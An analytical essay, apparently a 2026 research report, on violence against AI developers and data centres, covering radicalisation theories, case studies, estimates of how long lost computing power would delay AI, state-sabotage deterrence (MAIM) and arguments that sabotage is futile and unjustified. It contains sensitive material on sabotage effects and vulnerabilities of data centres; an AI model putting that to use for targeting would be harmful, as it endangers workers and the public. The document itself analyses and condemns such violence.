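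Veilleux-Lepage expects some people in this position to shift their blame to a visible target, such as a well-known chief executive or a nearby data centre. If guards protect the executive, an attacker may choose someone easier to reach, such as a university researcher or the councillor who approved the data centre. Researchers call this a substitution effect.

He thinks the industry adds to the anger through "AI evangelism", in which business leaders present AI as inevitable and about to change everything (The National, 2026). Such talk may also narrow the accountability gap, since an executive who claims to be transforming the world is easy to blame for the results.

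Veilleux-Lepage also describes a "demonstrative attacker", who would break into a data centre to show how poorly protected it is and force governments to act. His model is Greenpeace France, which crashed a Superman-shaped drone into a building at the Bugey nuclear power station in July 2018. A parliamentary inquiry criticised the security failings within days. None of the attackers in the table had this aim. Greenpeace's stunt was closer to civil disobedience than to terrorism, so a company that planned for "demonstrative attackers" might treat protesters as terrorists.

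### Which cases fit

Lubrano defines anti-technology extremism by its ultimate goal, the eradication of technology. Only Kaczynski and ITS clearly fit that definition. The Vulkangruppe is a doubtful case because its list of targets included yachts and golf courses, which suggests that it hates wealth at least as much as machines. Lubrano also includes the attacks on Altman's and Gibson's homes in his account of anti-technology terrorism, while noting that the attackers had no ties to a particular ideology or network. His definition does not clearly cover these attacks, since a note reading "No Data Centers" does not call for the eradication of technology.

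The two tracks describe most of the targets since 1970 well. They fit SHAC less well, because it pressured banks and insurers that had no special role in technology, and they do not fit the ByteDance intern at all. Lubrano's explanation of attacks on infrastructure is also too narrow. The Meudon cell's published complaint was about Equinix's alleged complicity in war and surveillance, not about bringing down civilisation.

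Veilleux-Lepage explains such cases better, arguing that some attackers choose a site because it enables harm elsewhere. In 1982, for example, a Canadian group bombed a Litton Industries plant that made guidance parts for cruise missiles. The Sterling Hall bombers chose their target for the same reason.

His idea that people turn to violence when lawful channels seem closed fits the machine-breakers best. The Luddites had lost their old legal protections and could not form unions, and the Swing rioters could not vote. But neither group faced an accountability gap, because knitters knew which hosier had cut their pay and labourers knew whose barn held the threshing machine. People can evidently turn to violence against technology even when they know whom to blame.

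Gibson's case is similar. He had publicly supported a data centre a few days before the shooting, so the attacker did not have to search for someone responsible. The Soufan Center suggests that threats against local officials confirm the predicted shift from protected executives to easier targets. A simpler explanation is that officials are threatened because they decide whether data centres get built. Nobody has shown that the Indianapolis attacker wanted to harm an executive.

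Lawful channels were also open in Indianapolis, where residents had been protesting against the project. The attacker may not have believed that protest would work. But if mistakenly believing this is enough to fit the theory, the theory is hard to test, because almost anyone who turns to violence can say that nothing else would have worked.

### Blaming executives for a future catastrophe

The accountability gap does little to explain the attack on Altman's home. The concept applies to harm that has already happened and that nobody seems to have caused. The document attributed to Moreno-Gama was about a catastrophe that had not happened, and it listed the executives, board members and investors whom its author blamed.

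A defender of the theory could reply that no court will punish an executive for an extinction that has not occurred, and that no court would exist afterwards. This is true, but it means that there is no remedy, while the people responsible can still be identified, at least in the attacker's mind. The tempo problem therefore explains the case better. An attacker who believes AI companies will build something lethal before governments can restrain them may see no point in waiting for a law.

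Veilleux-Lepage treats the fear of extinction as a separate kind of grievance because it is entirely about the future. He says it leads to violence only if a person finds warnings of extinction credible and believes that lawful alternatives have failed. He also expects such a person to target supply chains, equipment or key staff because their loss would delay AI.

The alleged attack does not fit that last expectation well. Altman is a public face of AI, but OpenAI could replace him, and setting fire to its offices would not destroy its models. The document's author wrote that he had to "lead by example", which fits Lubrano's account of attacks on representatives much better. Veilleux-Lepage's theory helps explain the sense of urgency, and Lubrano's helps explain the choice of target.

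Neither theory explains why this man allegedly acted. According to The Soufan Center, he had joined a group that wants to pause AI development and posted regularly on its Discord server. Its other members had heard the same warnings and seen the same lack of regulation. The group later distanced itself from the attack. His lawyer cites acute mental illness, but the podcast remark suggests that he may have been thinking about violence before his condition became acute.

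### Why so few people attack

Millions of people worry about their jobs, their electricity bills or the dangers of AI, but only a handful have attacked anyone. Theories that attribute violence to such common grievances seem to predict far more of it than has occurred.

Veilleux-Lepage accepts the point and replies that the conditions he describes are necessary but not sufficient. He relies on existing research into how individuals become violent. The psychologist Fathali Moghaddam compared the process to a staircase, with many people who feel unfairly treated on the ground floor and fewer on each floor above. Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko distinguish between adopting radical opinions and taking radical action, since most people with radical opinions never act on them.

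Anti-Tech Resistance, the French movement inspired by Kaczynski, illustrates that distinction. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports that the movement now calls itself Anti-Tech Revolution and still uses only legal, non-violent means. Its members accept much more of Kaczynski's theory than appears in the Indianapolis attacker's note. Even believing that technology must be abolished, and that reform cannot achieve this, does not reliably lead to violence.

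A grievance can cause violence even if almost no one who has it becomes violent. Suppose that one person in ten million would attack an AI target in a given year, and that a serious grievance raises this to one in a million. The grievance makes an attack ten times as likely, yet 999,999 of every million aggrieved people would not attack that year. Reducing the grievance could therefore prevent attacks, but knowing who has it is almost useless for identifying attackers, which is another reason why screening critics works badly.

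The ByteDance case also casts doubt on the word "necessary", because the intern allegedly damaged AI training over a quarrel about his team's resources, not a grievance about AI's effect on society. Veilleux-Lepage could answer that his theory concerns only political violence arising from AI. But if the theory covers only attacks that arise from grievances about AI, such grievances are necessary by definition. The more useful claims are that an accountability gap or a closed channel makes violence more likely. Testing them would require comparing places or people with and without these conditions, as Caprettini and Voth compared parishes with and without threshing machines. Veilleux-Lepage calls his work a theoretical framework and has not tested it this way.

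### The missing data

Such a test would need a reliable list of attacks, but Lubrano writes that there is no comprehensive global database of anti-technology violence, and that existing databases often list these attacks under other categories. Researchers have frequently labelled even Kaczynski an environmentalist.

According to Lubrano, left-wing and anarchist attacks made up 46 per cent of the terrorist attacks Europol recorded in 2023, 26 per cent in 2024 and 36 per cent in 2025. These shares include foiled and failed attacks, and they do not measure how many attacks were directed against technology. A share can also rise because other kinds of terrorism have declined.

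Definitions matter just as much. Jesse Humpal reviewed fifty years of attacks on American infrastructure and counted 194 acts of domestic terrorism between 1970 and mid-2025. He also gives a figure of 163 direct incidents on the electricity grid in 2022 alone. Both figures can be right only if most of the grid incidents did not count as terrorism.

Lubrano proposes recoding the attacks in existing databases. This would help, but it could inflate the total if researchers counted every attack that damaged a machine or mentioned one. He treats the sabotage of French high-speed railways before the 2024 Olympics, which affected about 800,000 passengers, as part of the pattern. But the people who claimed responsibility denounced nationalism and mass policing, and Lubrano says only that their concern was "potentially linked" to AI surveillance. A useful database would record the target separately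 from the motive and note whether the evidence for the motive is a conviction, a charge, a verified statement or a guess.

Without such a database, Lubrano's claim of a "quiet escalation" over recent years is plausible but unproven. Several serious attacks occurred close together in 2026. But journalists and researchers also began looking much harder for anti-technology motives after the attack on Altman, and would have found more cases even if the actual number had stayed the same.

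### The San Diego mosque attack

Some cases that people count as anti-technology violence involve AI only slightly. On 18 May 2026 two teenagers, Cain Clark and Caleb Vazquez, killed three people at the Islamic Center of San Diego and then themselves. Abrams's *In the Worldview of the San Diego Mosque Shooters* argues that anti-technology extremism, as well as bigotry, drove them.

Their manifesto gives her some support. Clark devoted a section to the "industrial complex" and called sabotaging it the "first step" towards freeing mankind. Both attackers named Kaczynski as an inspiration. They also described themselves as ecofascists, a label for far-right extremists who combine environmentalism with white nationalism. But Abrams also cites Vazquez's use of the phrase "AI slop", which is very weak evidence because "slop" was Merriam-Webster's word of the year in 2025 and even people who use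 AI every day say it.

The San Diego shooting should count as an attack on Muslims. Most of what is publicly known about the manifesto suggests motives other than opposition to technology. The Los Angeles Times' *San Diego attackers' hate manifesto targeted many groups* (2026) describes 75 pages of hatred for Muslims, Jews, Black people, Latinos and LGBTQ people. The manifesto's title honoured the man who murdered 51 people in attacks on Muslims in Christchurch, New Zealand. Investigators classified the shooting as a likely hate crime. ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism, calls it a recognisable form of neo-Nazi accelerationist violence, which is meant to hasten society's collapse. Abrams herself concedes that technology was not the main target.

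Vazquez was also ill, according to his mother. Riddle (2026) reports in *Parents of San Diego mosque gunman say a mental health facility failed* that she is suing a treatment facility where she says he was living while receiving care for depression and psychotic episodes. According to the lawsuit, the FBI had warned her four days before the attack about his online comments on school shootings. Theories about social conditions leave out such personal histories. Most people with these illnesses never attack anyone, though, so explaining violence by a diagnosis has the same weakness as explaining it by a grievance.

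### The White House plot and the Zizians

The June plot against a martial arts event at the White House has only a weak link to data centres, although the Miami Herald presented it as a sign that anger over AI infrastructure was turning violent. The link comes from a suspect's mother, who told a detective that the people her son had met online complained about data centres and about the handling of files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *FBI thwarted attack targeting White House UFC show, director says* (2026).

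The suspect allegedly said the attack was meant to start a revolution. The Spokesman-Review's *Suspects charged with plot to attack White House UFC event* reports that, in chats obtained by the government, he named members of Congress as targets and referred to donations from pro-Israel groups. In July a grand jury indicted eight men for conspiring to support terrorists and to commit murder. Their alleged targets included the president, the vice-president, Israel's prime minister and Elon Musk. The Department of Justice's *Federal Grand Jury Indicts 8 Men in Conspiracies Related to Plot* mentions neither AI nor data centres. Musk owns an AI company, but he is also extremely rich and politically prominent, and the announcement does not explain why the men allegedly targeted him.

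HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* names the Zizians, the group around Ziz LaSota, in its discussion of anti-technology extremism. LaSota wrote about veganism, an unusual theory of the brain and the dangers of AI. Investigators have linked the group to killings, but no public evidence shows that its members killed anyone to stop AI development. Californian prosecutors allege that an associate killed a landlord to stop him testifying about an earlier attack, and a border patrol agent died in a shoot-out after a traffic stop. The charges against LaSota in Maryland in 2025 concerned trespassing, weapons and drugs. A shared interest in AI may help explain how the group's members met.

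Such decisions greatly affect the totals. Between April and June 2026 there were two serious American attacks with published evidence that AI or data centres were the main grievance: those on Altman's and Gibson's homes. A researcher who also counted the shots allegedly fired at Altman's house two days after the firebombing, the San Diego attack, the White House plot and the explosion at the Mesa substation would report six.

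### Foreign accounts

Another suggested explanation for the hostility to AI is that foreign governments amplify it with fake accounts. This is plausible because they have done so in similar disputes. In 2018 the staff of a US House committee counted about 9,000 posts on American energy issues from accounts tied to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake accounts.

Posts like these may have little effect. In a 2023 paper, Gregory Eady and colleagues studied Americans' exposure to the same company's Twitter accounts during the 2016 election. They reported that 1 per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure and found no meaningful link between seeing the posts and changes in attitudes or voting.

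A researcher could show that foreign accounts matter in the dispute over AI only by establishing who ran them, how many people saw their posts and whether those people then behaved differently. No investigator has publicly linked such an account to the attacks on Altman's or Gibson's homes. Foreign accounts are also unlikely to have caused the local campaigns against data centres, because the campaigners organise in private chats and spend much of their time reading council agendas.

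## Whether sabotage could slow AI development

No attack by opponents of AI is known to have delayed a model. But the attacks so far have been small, so they don't show what a much larger campaign could do. Developers add computing power so fast that they would soon make up even a heavy loss, and a simple formula gives a rough estimate of how soon. Sabotage could also affect AI indirectly, by changing how companies, governments and the public behave.

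### The delay from lost computing power

Suppose that the computing power available for AI grows by a factor of g each year, and that saboteurs destroy a fraction f of it. The remainder is 1 − f of the old level. After t years it has grown to (1 − f) × g^t, which equals the old level when

t = ln(1/(1 − f)) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

The right value of g depends on what one measures. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months (a factor of about 2.5 a year). It also reports that the computing used to train the most notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010. Training compute can grow faster than supercomputer performance because developers can also run each machine for longer. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated that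 training compute for the most capable models was growing by a factor of four to five a year. None of these figures measures the world's total stock of AI chips, which would be the best basis for judging an attack on the whole industry.

| Computing lost | Delay at g = 2.5 | Delay at g = 4.1 | Delay at g = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 days | 3 days | 2 days |
| 5% | 20 days | 13 days | 12 days |
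| 20% | 89 days | 58 days | 51 days |
| 50% | 276 days | 179 days | 157 days |

Losing a fifth of all computing power would therefore set AI development back by about three months at the slowest of these rates and seven weeks at the fastest. No saboteur has come close to destroying that much. Cleanview puts the capacity of American data centres of all kinds at 65 gigawatts, so a fifth would be 13 gigawatts. A 300-megawatt site is less than half a per cent of the total. If AI chips were spread evenly across that capacity, losing such a site would set the country back by about two days.

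AI chips are not spread evenly, and a developer with half of its chips on one campus could lose much more. By the formula, losing that half would delay it by nine months at g = 2.5, unless it rented chips or moved the work to another site. But only that developer would be delayed, because its competitors would still have all their chips.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that AI progress follows computing power, but progress also comes from better methods, which let developers get the same result with fewer chips. If such methods cut the computing needed by two-thirds each year, a developer that lost a fifth of its chips would recover its old capability in less than six weeks, even at the slowest growth rate. But researchers need chips to test new methods, so a large loss would probably slow that work too.

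It also assumes that computing power keeps growing in proportion to what survives. But attacks on data centres would leave chip factories running, so new chips would arrive as planned and only the destroyed ones would be missing. At g = 2.5, the industry would have 2.3 times its pre-attack computing power after a year, instead of 2.5 times. That gap equals about one month of growth, down from the original three-month delay.

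Reducing the growth rate has a larger effect. If growth fell from 2.5 times a year to 1.5 times for a single year, developers would end that year nearly seven months behind. Laws, treaties and a fall in investment could all slow growth. Sabotage could do so only by frightening people out of building or investing, as machine-breakers may have frightened some English farmers out of buying threshing machines.

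### Rivals and open models

The effect on AI as a whole also depends on how far behind the other developers are. One measure is the gap between closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

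If every closed developer stopped work, open-weight developers would match today's best models in about four months at their present pace. They might take longer, because some reportedly train on the output of closed models. The gap between open and closed models also varies by task. Epoch AI's October 2026 analysis *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

Sabotage that delayed the leading company by three months would slow AI development very little, because a closed competitor is probably closer behind the leader than the open models are. Destroying a building also could not undo the release of an open-weight model, because thousands of people may already have copies.

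### What states could do

Governments have much better means of sabotage than activists. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of such sabotage could restrain the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. It calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

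"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a state that built superintelligence first could dominate every other state if it kept control of it, and would endanger everyone, including itself, if it did not. Rivals would see a threat to their survival in both cases, so they would disable the project before it was finished. A government that could foresee this would have little reason to race to build superintelligence, so the race would stall even without a treaty.

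In their account, states would begin with spying and covert interference in training, then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strikes on data centres. They think no government could reliably protect a project against all of these. Burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still get in.

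To keep the standoff from turning into a war, Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to agree in advance on what each level of sabotage means, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a site that only runs chatbots. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 survey of policy options, agrees that such a standoff might arise by default, but adds that it would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and was able to sabotage it.

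### Doubts about mutual sabotage

Some critics doubt that the nuclear comparison works. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets out the difference in a formal model. A state gains from a nuclear first strike only if the prize exceeds

V = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

where I is the cost of acting, D is the damage from nuclear war and π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate. If I is 1 and D is 100, a state with an even chance of success needs a prize worth more than 102. If its chance falls to one in ten, the prize must exceed 910. Weapons that can survive a first strike therefore make peace more attractive.

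In the model, a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can do, offers no such protection. A state that wins the race and controls its AI would be too dominant for the loser to retaliate. If the winner can't control its AI, the other state suffers too, whether or not it held back.

This objection damages MAIM less than it seems to, because MAIM relies on sabotage before the race is over, when the losing side can still act. But much depends on timing, since a government that learned of a rival's breakthrough a month too late would have no threat left to make. An AI project is harder to recognise than a missile launch because it can look ordinary until shortly before it succeeds. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, is also sceptical, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence of this kind would work only if the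 main players already believed in it, and would probably be temporary.

Others worry about the threats themselves. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assess the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, written for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, they call threatening to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project "unilateral and coercive". The article replies that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, and that spies and military hackers would prepare such operations anyway. They probably would, but preparing an attack in secret is different from threatening one publicly, which may deter a rival or convince it to hurry.

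RAND researchers have since proposed alternatives. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should make its AI industry harder to disrupt, so that attacking it would achieve less.

MAIM requires data centres to stay vulnerable, and Hendrycks and his co-authors compare fortifying them to building the missile defences that the superpowers agreed to limit in 1972. But a developer that keeps checkpoints and spare capacity elsewhere as a precaution against fire also becomes harder for a foreign government to stop. It would be unreasonable to ask companies to stay exposed to arson for the sake of a deterrence theory, so MAIM may become less workable as ordinary protection improves.

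### Why small groups could not do the same

None of MAIM's main premises holds for a small group. An intelligence service can watch many projects for years and sabotage one again whenever it recovers. A cell of activists usually attacks once or twice, at whatever site it can reach, and knows little about what is happening inside the projects. It also has almost no way of reaching developers in other countries, who would benefit from the damage to their competitors.

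Deterrence also requires someone to bargain with. A government that threatens a rival's project can promise not to attack if the rival accepts inspections, and the rival can judge whether to believe it. An anonymous cell cannot promise that other cells will hold back, or even prove that it carried out the last attack, so a company that gave in to one group would have no assurance against attacks by others.

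Private sabotage could make a standoff between states more dangerous. If a fire stopped a large training run during a crisis, the country's government might blame a foreign power and retaliate. Hendrycks and his co-authors want the stages of escalation to be clear so that nobody misreads an attack. They also want to keep advanced AI chips away from extremist groups, and they do not call for private citizens to enforce the standoff.

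### Indirect effects on the industry and its critics

Even if damage from sabotage does not slow AI development, fear might, by leading researchers to leave or investors to withdraw. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the firebombing of Sam Altman's home raised concern in Silicon Valley that such violence would become more common. Harassment drove one neuroscientist in Los Angeles out of research on monkeys, but AI companies can pay for guards and replace people who leave. A threatened team may also become more determined.

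Extra security and insurance would cost the largest developers very little compared with computing. Suppose a site employs 100 more guards at $100,000 each, and its insurer charges an additional 0.2 per cent a year on $3 billion of chips. The total, $16 million a year, would pay for only 80 hours of computing if the site's 100,000 chips cost $200,000 an hour to run. A university or a start-up would struggle much more to afford a similar increase, so fear of sabotage could strengthen the largest developers, which saboteurs most want to stop.

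Insurers or landlords might refuse to deal with a site at any price, as they did with Huntingdon Life Sciences. Developers could then build in remote places or in countries that tolerate less protest. Moving would delay some projects, but it would also take them away from the voters and regulators who now have some influence over them.

Attacks also give companies a good reason to be secretive. A developer that fears arson will publish less about where its data centres are, who works there and what they are training. *Against racing to AGI* points out that secrecy conflicts with the transparency needed for public debate and accountability. Inspections under a treaty would need even more openness, so sabotage intended to restrain AI would make it harder to check whether developers were complying.

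Attacks also harm lawful critics of AI. Sharon Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that, after the attack on Altman's home, both groups condemned the violence and said the suspect had never been a member. The Soufan Center found that he had posted on a campaign group's Discord server, but this does not contradict their statement, because people can often join an online chat without joining the organisation. The groups still had to answer for someone they did not control. American police were already treating ordinary complaints about data centres as possible warning signs, and each new attack makes that easier to defend.

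### How radical tactics affect support for moderates

Some activists hope that a violent minority will make moderate campaigners look reasonable. Social scientists call such a minority a radical flank and have tested its effect by asking people to read about imaginary or disguised protest groups.

Radical tactics nearly always reduce support for the groups that use them. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg et al., 2020) reports six experiments on causes that included animal rights and opposition to abortion. Participants gave less support to movements that blocked roads or vandalised property. In five of the six, they also became less supportive of the movement's central cause.

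Moderate groups sometimes gain support when another group in their movement uses radical tactics. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments with 2,772 participants, who first read about a group that used either peaceful or radical tactics. In the climate experiment, the radical group damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. All participants then read the same description of a second, moderate group. Those who had read about radical tactics supported the moderate group slightly more than those who had read about peaceful ones.

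*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) used invented newspaper articles. The 485 British participants read about a campaign for greener food at a university, and the 455 American participants read about a campaign against fracking. The table compares support for the moderate group when the other group was peaceful and when it was radical. It leaves out participants who read that both groups were violent.

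| Experiment | People compared | Support beside a peaceful group | Support beside a radical group | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | About 1,100 | 5.01 | 5.25 | 0.14 |
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | About 1,650 | 69.3 | 73.2 | 0.14 |
| Dasch and colleagues, British university | 319 | 3.36 | 4.12 | 0.50 |
| Dasch and colleagues, American fracking | 305 | 3.56 | 3.83 | 0.16 (not significant) |

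A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary, and a difference of 0.14 standard deviations is small. The largest gain came from the British sample, in which nearly everyone already sympathised with environmental causes. In the American experiment, moderates gained significantly only among sympathisers. Support for the radicals in that experiment was 0.54 standard deviations lower when people could compare them with a moderate group instead of another violent one.

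The design may also make the moderates look better than they would in practice. Simpson and colleagues warn that people who read about two groups within minutes are likely to contrast them, whereas people who hear about them weeks apart may lump them together. They add that a movement's opponents could cancel or reverse the benefit to moderates by convincing the public that the groups are the same. PauseAI and Stop AI are particularly vulnerable to this because few people could tell them apart.

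Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Dasch and colleagues cite earlier research which found that conservatives were more supportive of Black Lives Matter's policy goals where nearby protests had been partly violent. They also cite a study of Barcelona in which an unexpected riot reduced support for a protest movement. The finding most relevant to attacks on data centres is that Green parties won fewer votes near sites of environmental sabotage.

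Radical protest may still draw attention to a problem. Anthropocene Magazine (2025) describes experiments by Nylund and colleagues in which extreme climate protests reduced support for the activists but raised concern about climate change. *They're going too far*, a preprint on 1,407 Austrian adults, reports that moderate climate activists gained support by distancing themselves from radicals.

None of these experiments studied AI or attempted killings, so they are an uncertain guide to the effects of a firebombing. Seven months after the shooting in Indianapolis, voters still backed limits on data centres in nearly every local ballot. The violence evidently did not ruin the lawful campaign, but there is no way to know how people would have voted if the violence had not happened.

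### Whether preventing extinction could justify sabotage

A person who expects AI to kill everyone might accept all of this and still argue for sabotage. About eight billion people are alive, so an act that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average. Someone who counted only expected lives could conclude that this outweighed almost any damage. They could add that a short delay might be enough if it gave researchers time to find a fault or governments time to agree on a halt. *Against racing to AGI*, which does not recommend private sabotage, argues that time is valuable because, if development went twice as fast, researchers would have half as long to learn from each generation of AI before the next replaced it.

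By the same calculation, an attack that raised the chance of extinction by one in a million would cause 8,000 deaths on average. The number of lives at stake therefore does not show that an attack would help. That depends on whether it would make extinction less likely, and the evidence gives little reason to think it would. The delay would be days or weeks, a less careful competitor might take the lead, and the attacked company would have more reason to hurry and to hide its work.

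Eliezer Yudkowsky, who believes that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, makes a similar point in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, which he wrote after the attack on Altman's home. He argues that no executive, researcher or company is essential. If Google DeepMind's chief executive tried to shut it down, Google would replace him, and if a government ruined one company, others would buy its share of the chips. In his view, stopping 5 per cent of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than prevent 5 per cent of the deaths. He compares violence to a parent killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which would not work however desperate the parent was.

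One commenter thought the puppies were a poor comparison, because an attacker believes that Altman helps to cause the danger. Another objected to Yudkowsky's claim that non-violent movements succeed more often, arguing that victorious movements tend to hide or excuse their own violence. These are fair criticisms of the general claim, but neither commenter explained how a private attack could stop developers in several countries at once.

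Only governments could slow AI development, and they would need to cooperate for years. Yudkowsky wants a treaty that gathers the specialised chips into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. Rival powers would have to trust the inspections, and voters would have to accept the treaty's drawbacks. Violence by people who claim to support such a treaty would help opponents present the whole idea as extremist. Yudkowsky says that some people who favour faster AI development have openly taunted its critics for not being violent, which he takes as a sign that they expect violence to help their own side.

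An attack would be open to moral objection even if it had some chance of working. Most accounts of justified defence require that force be necessary, proportionate and directed at someone responsible for the threat. A cleaner or night guard at a data centre is no more responsible for the threat of extinction than Robert Fassnacht was for the Vietnam War. An engineer who believes she is making AI safer also differs greatly from someone pointing a gun. The attack would certainly harm its victim, but any benefit would depend on a series of guesses about technology and politics.

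Private judgement is especially unreliable when many people can act alone. Suppose that violence is not justified, and that 1,000 people independently consider whether it is, each with a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. About ten of them will conclude that it is justified, and the chance that at least one does is more than 99.99 per cent. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. Someone who is almost alone in thinking that they must attack should therefore suspect their own reasoning.

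### Enforcing a treaty and acting alone

Yudkowsky does not reject all force. He now says the airstrike in his 2023 *Time* essay was meant as a last resort if diplomacy failed. Under an international ban, a country would know the rule in advance and could avoid the strike by shutting down the data centre. He considers lawful force different in kind because it comes from a few known sources and is meant to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided", unlike a petrol bomb thrown at night.

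In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Zvi writes that the vast majority of prominent people who fear extinction from AI have for years condemned all violence except what the state needs to enforce the law. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* calls the attacks of April 2026 "morally wrong, and completely ineffectual".

The distinction leaves some questions about state force open. An airstrike could kill people in the building and start a war, a risk Yudkowsky would accept even with a nuclear-armed country such as North Korea. A country that never signed the treaty could say it had not agreed to the rule. Using force against it would look less like law enforcement and more like the sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors expect between rivals. Governments would need to settle these questions when they negotiated the treaty, and none of these questions gives private individuals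 a right to act.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that states do not always follow rules, and that people outside the government sometimes defend those rules better. The commenter cited the English Parliament's war against Charles I, which Parliament's supporters justified by the king's own violations of the law. The argument is serious under tyranny, where people have no other remedy, but much weaker in countries where opponents of AI can vote, sue and campaign.
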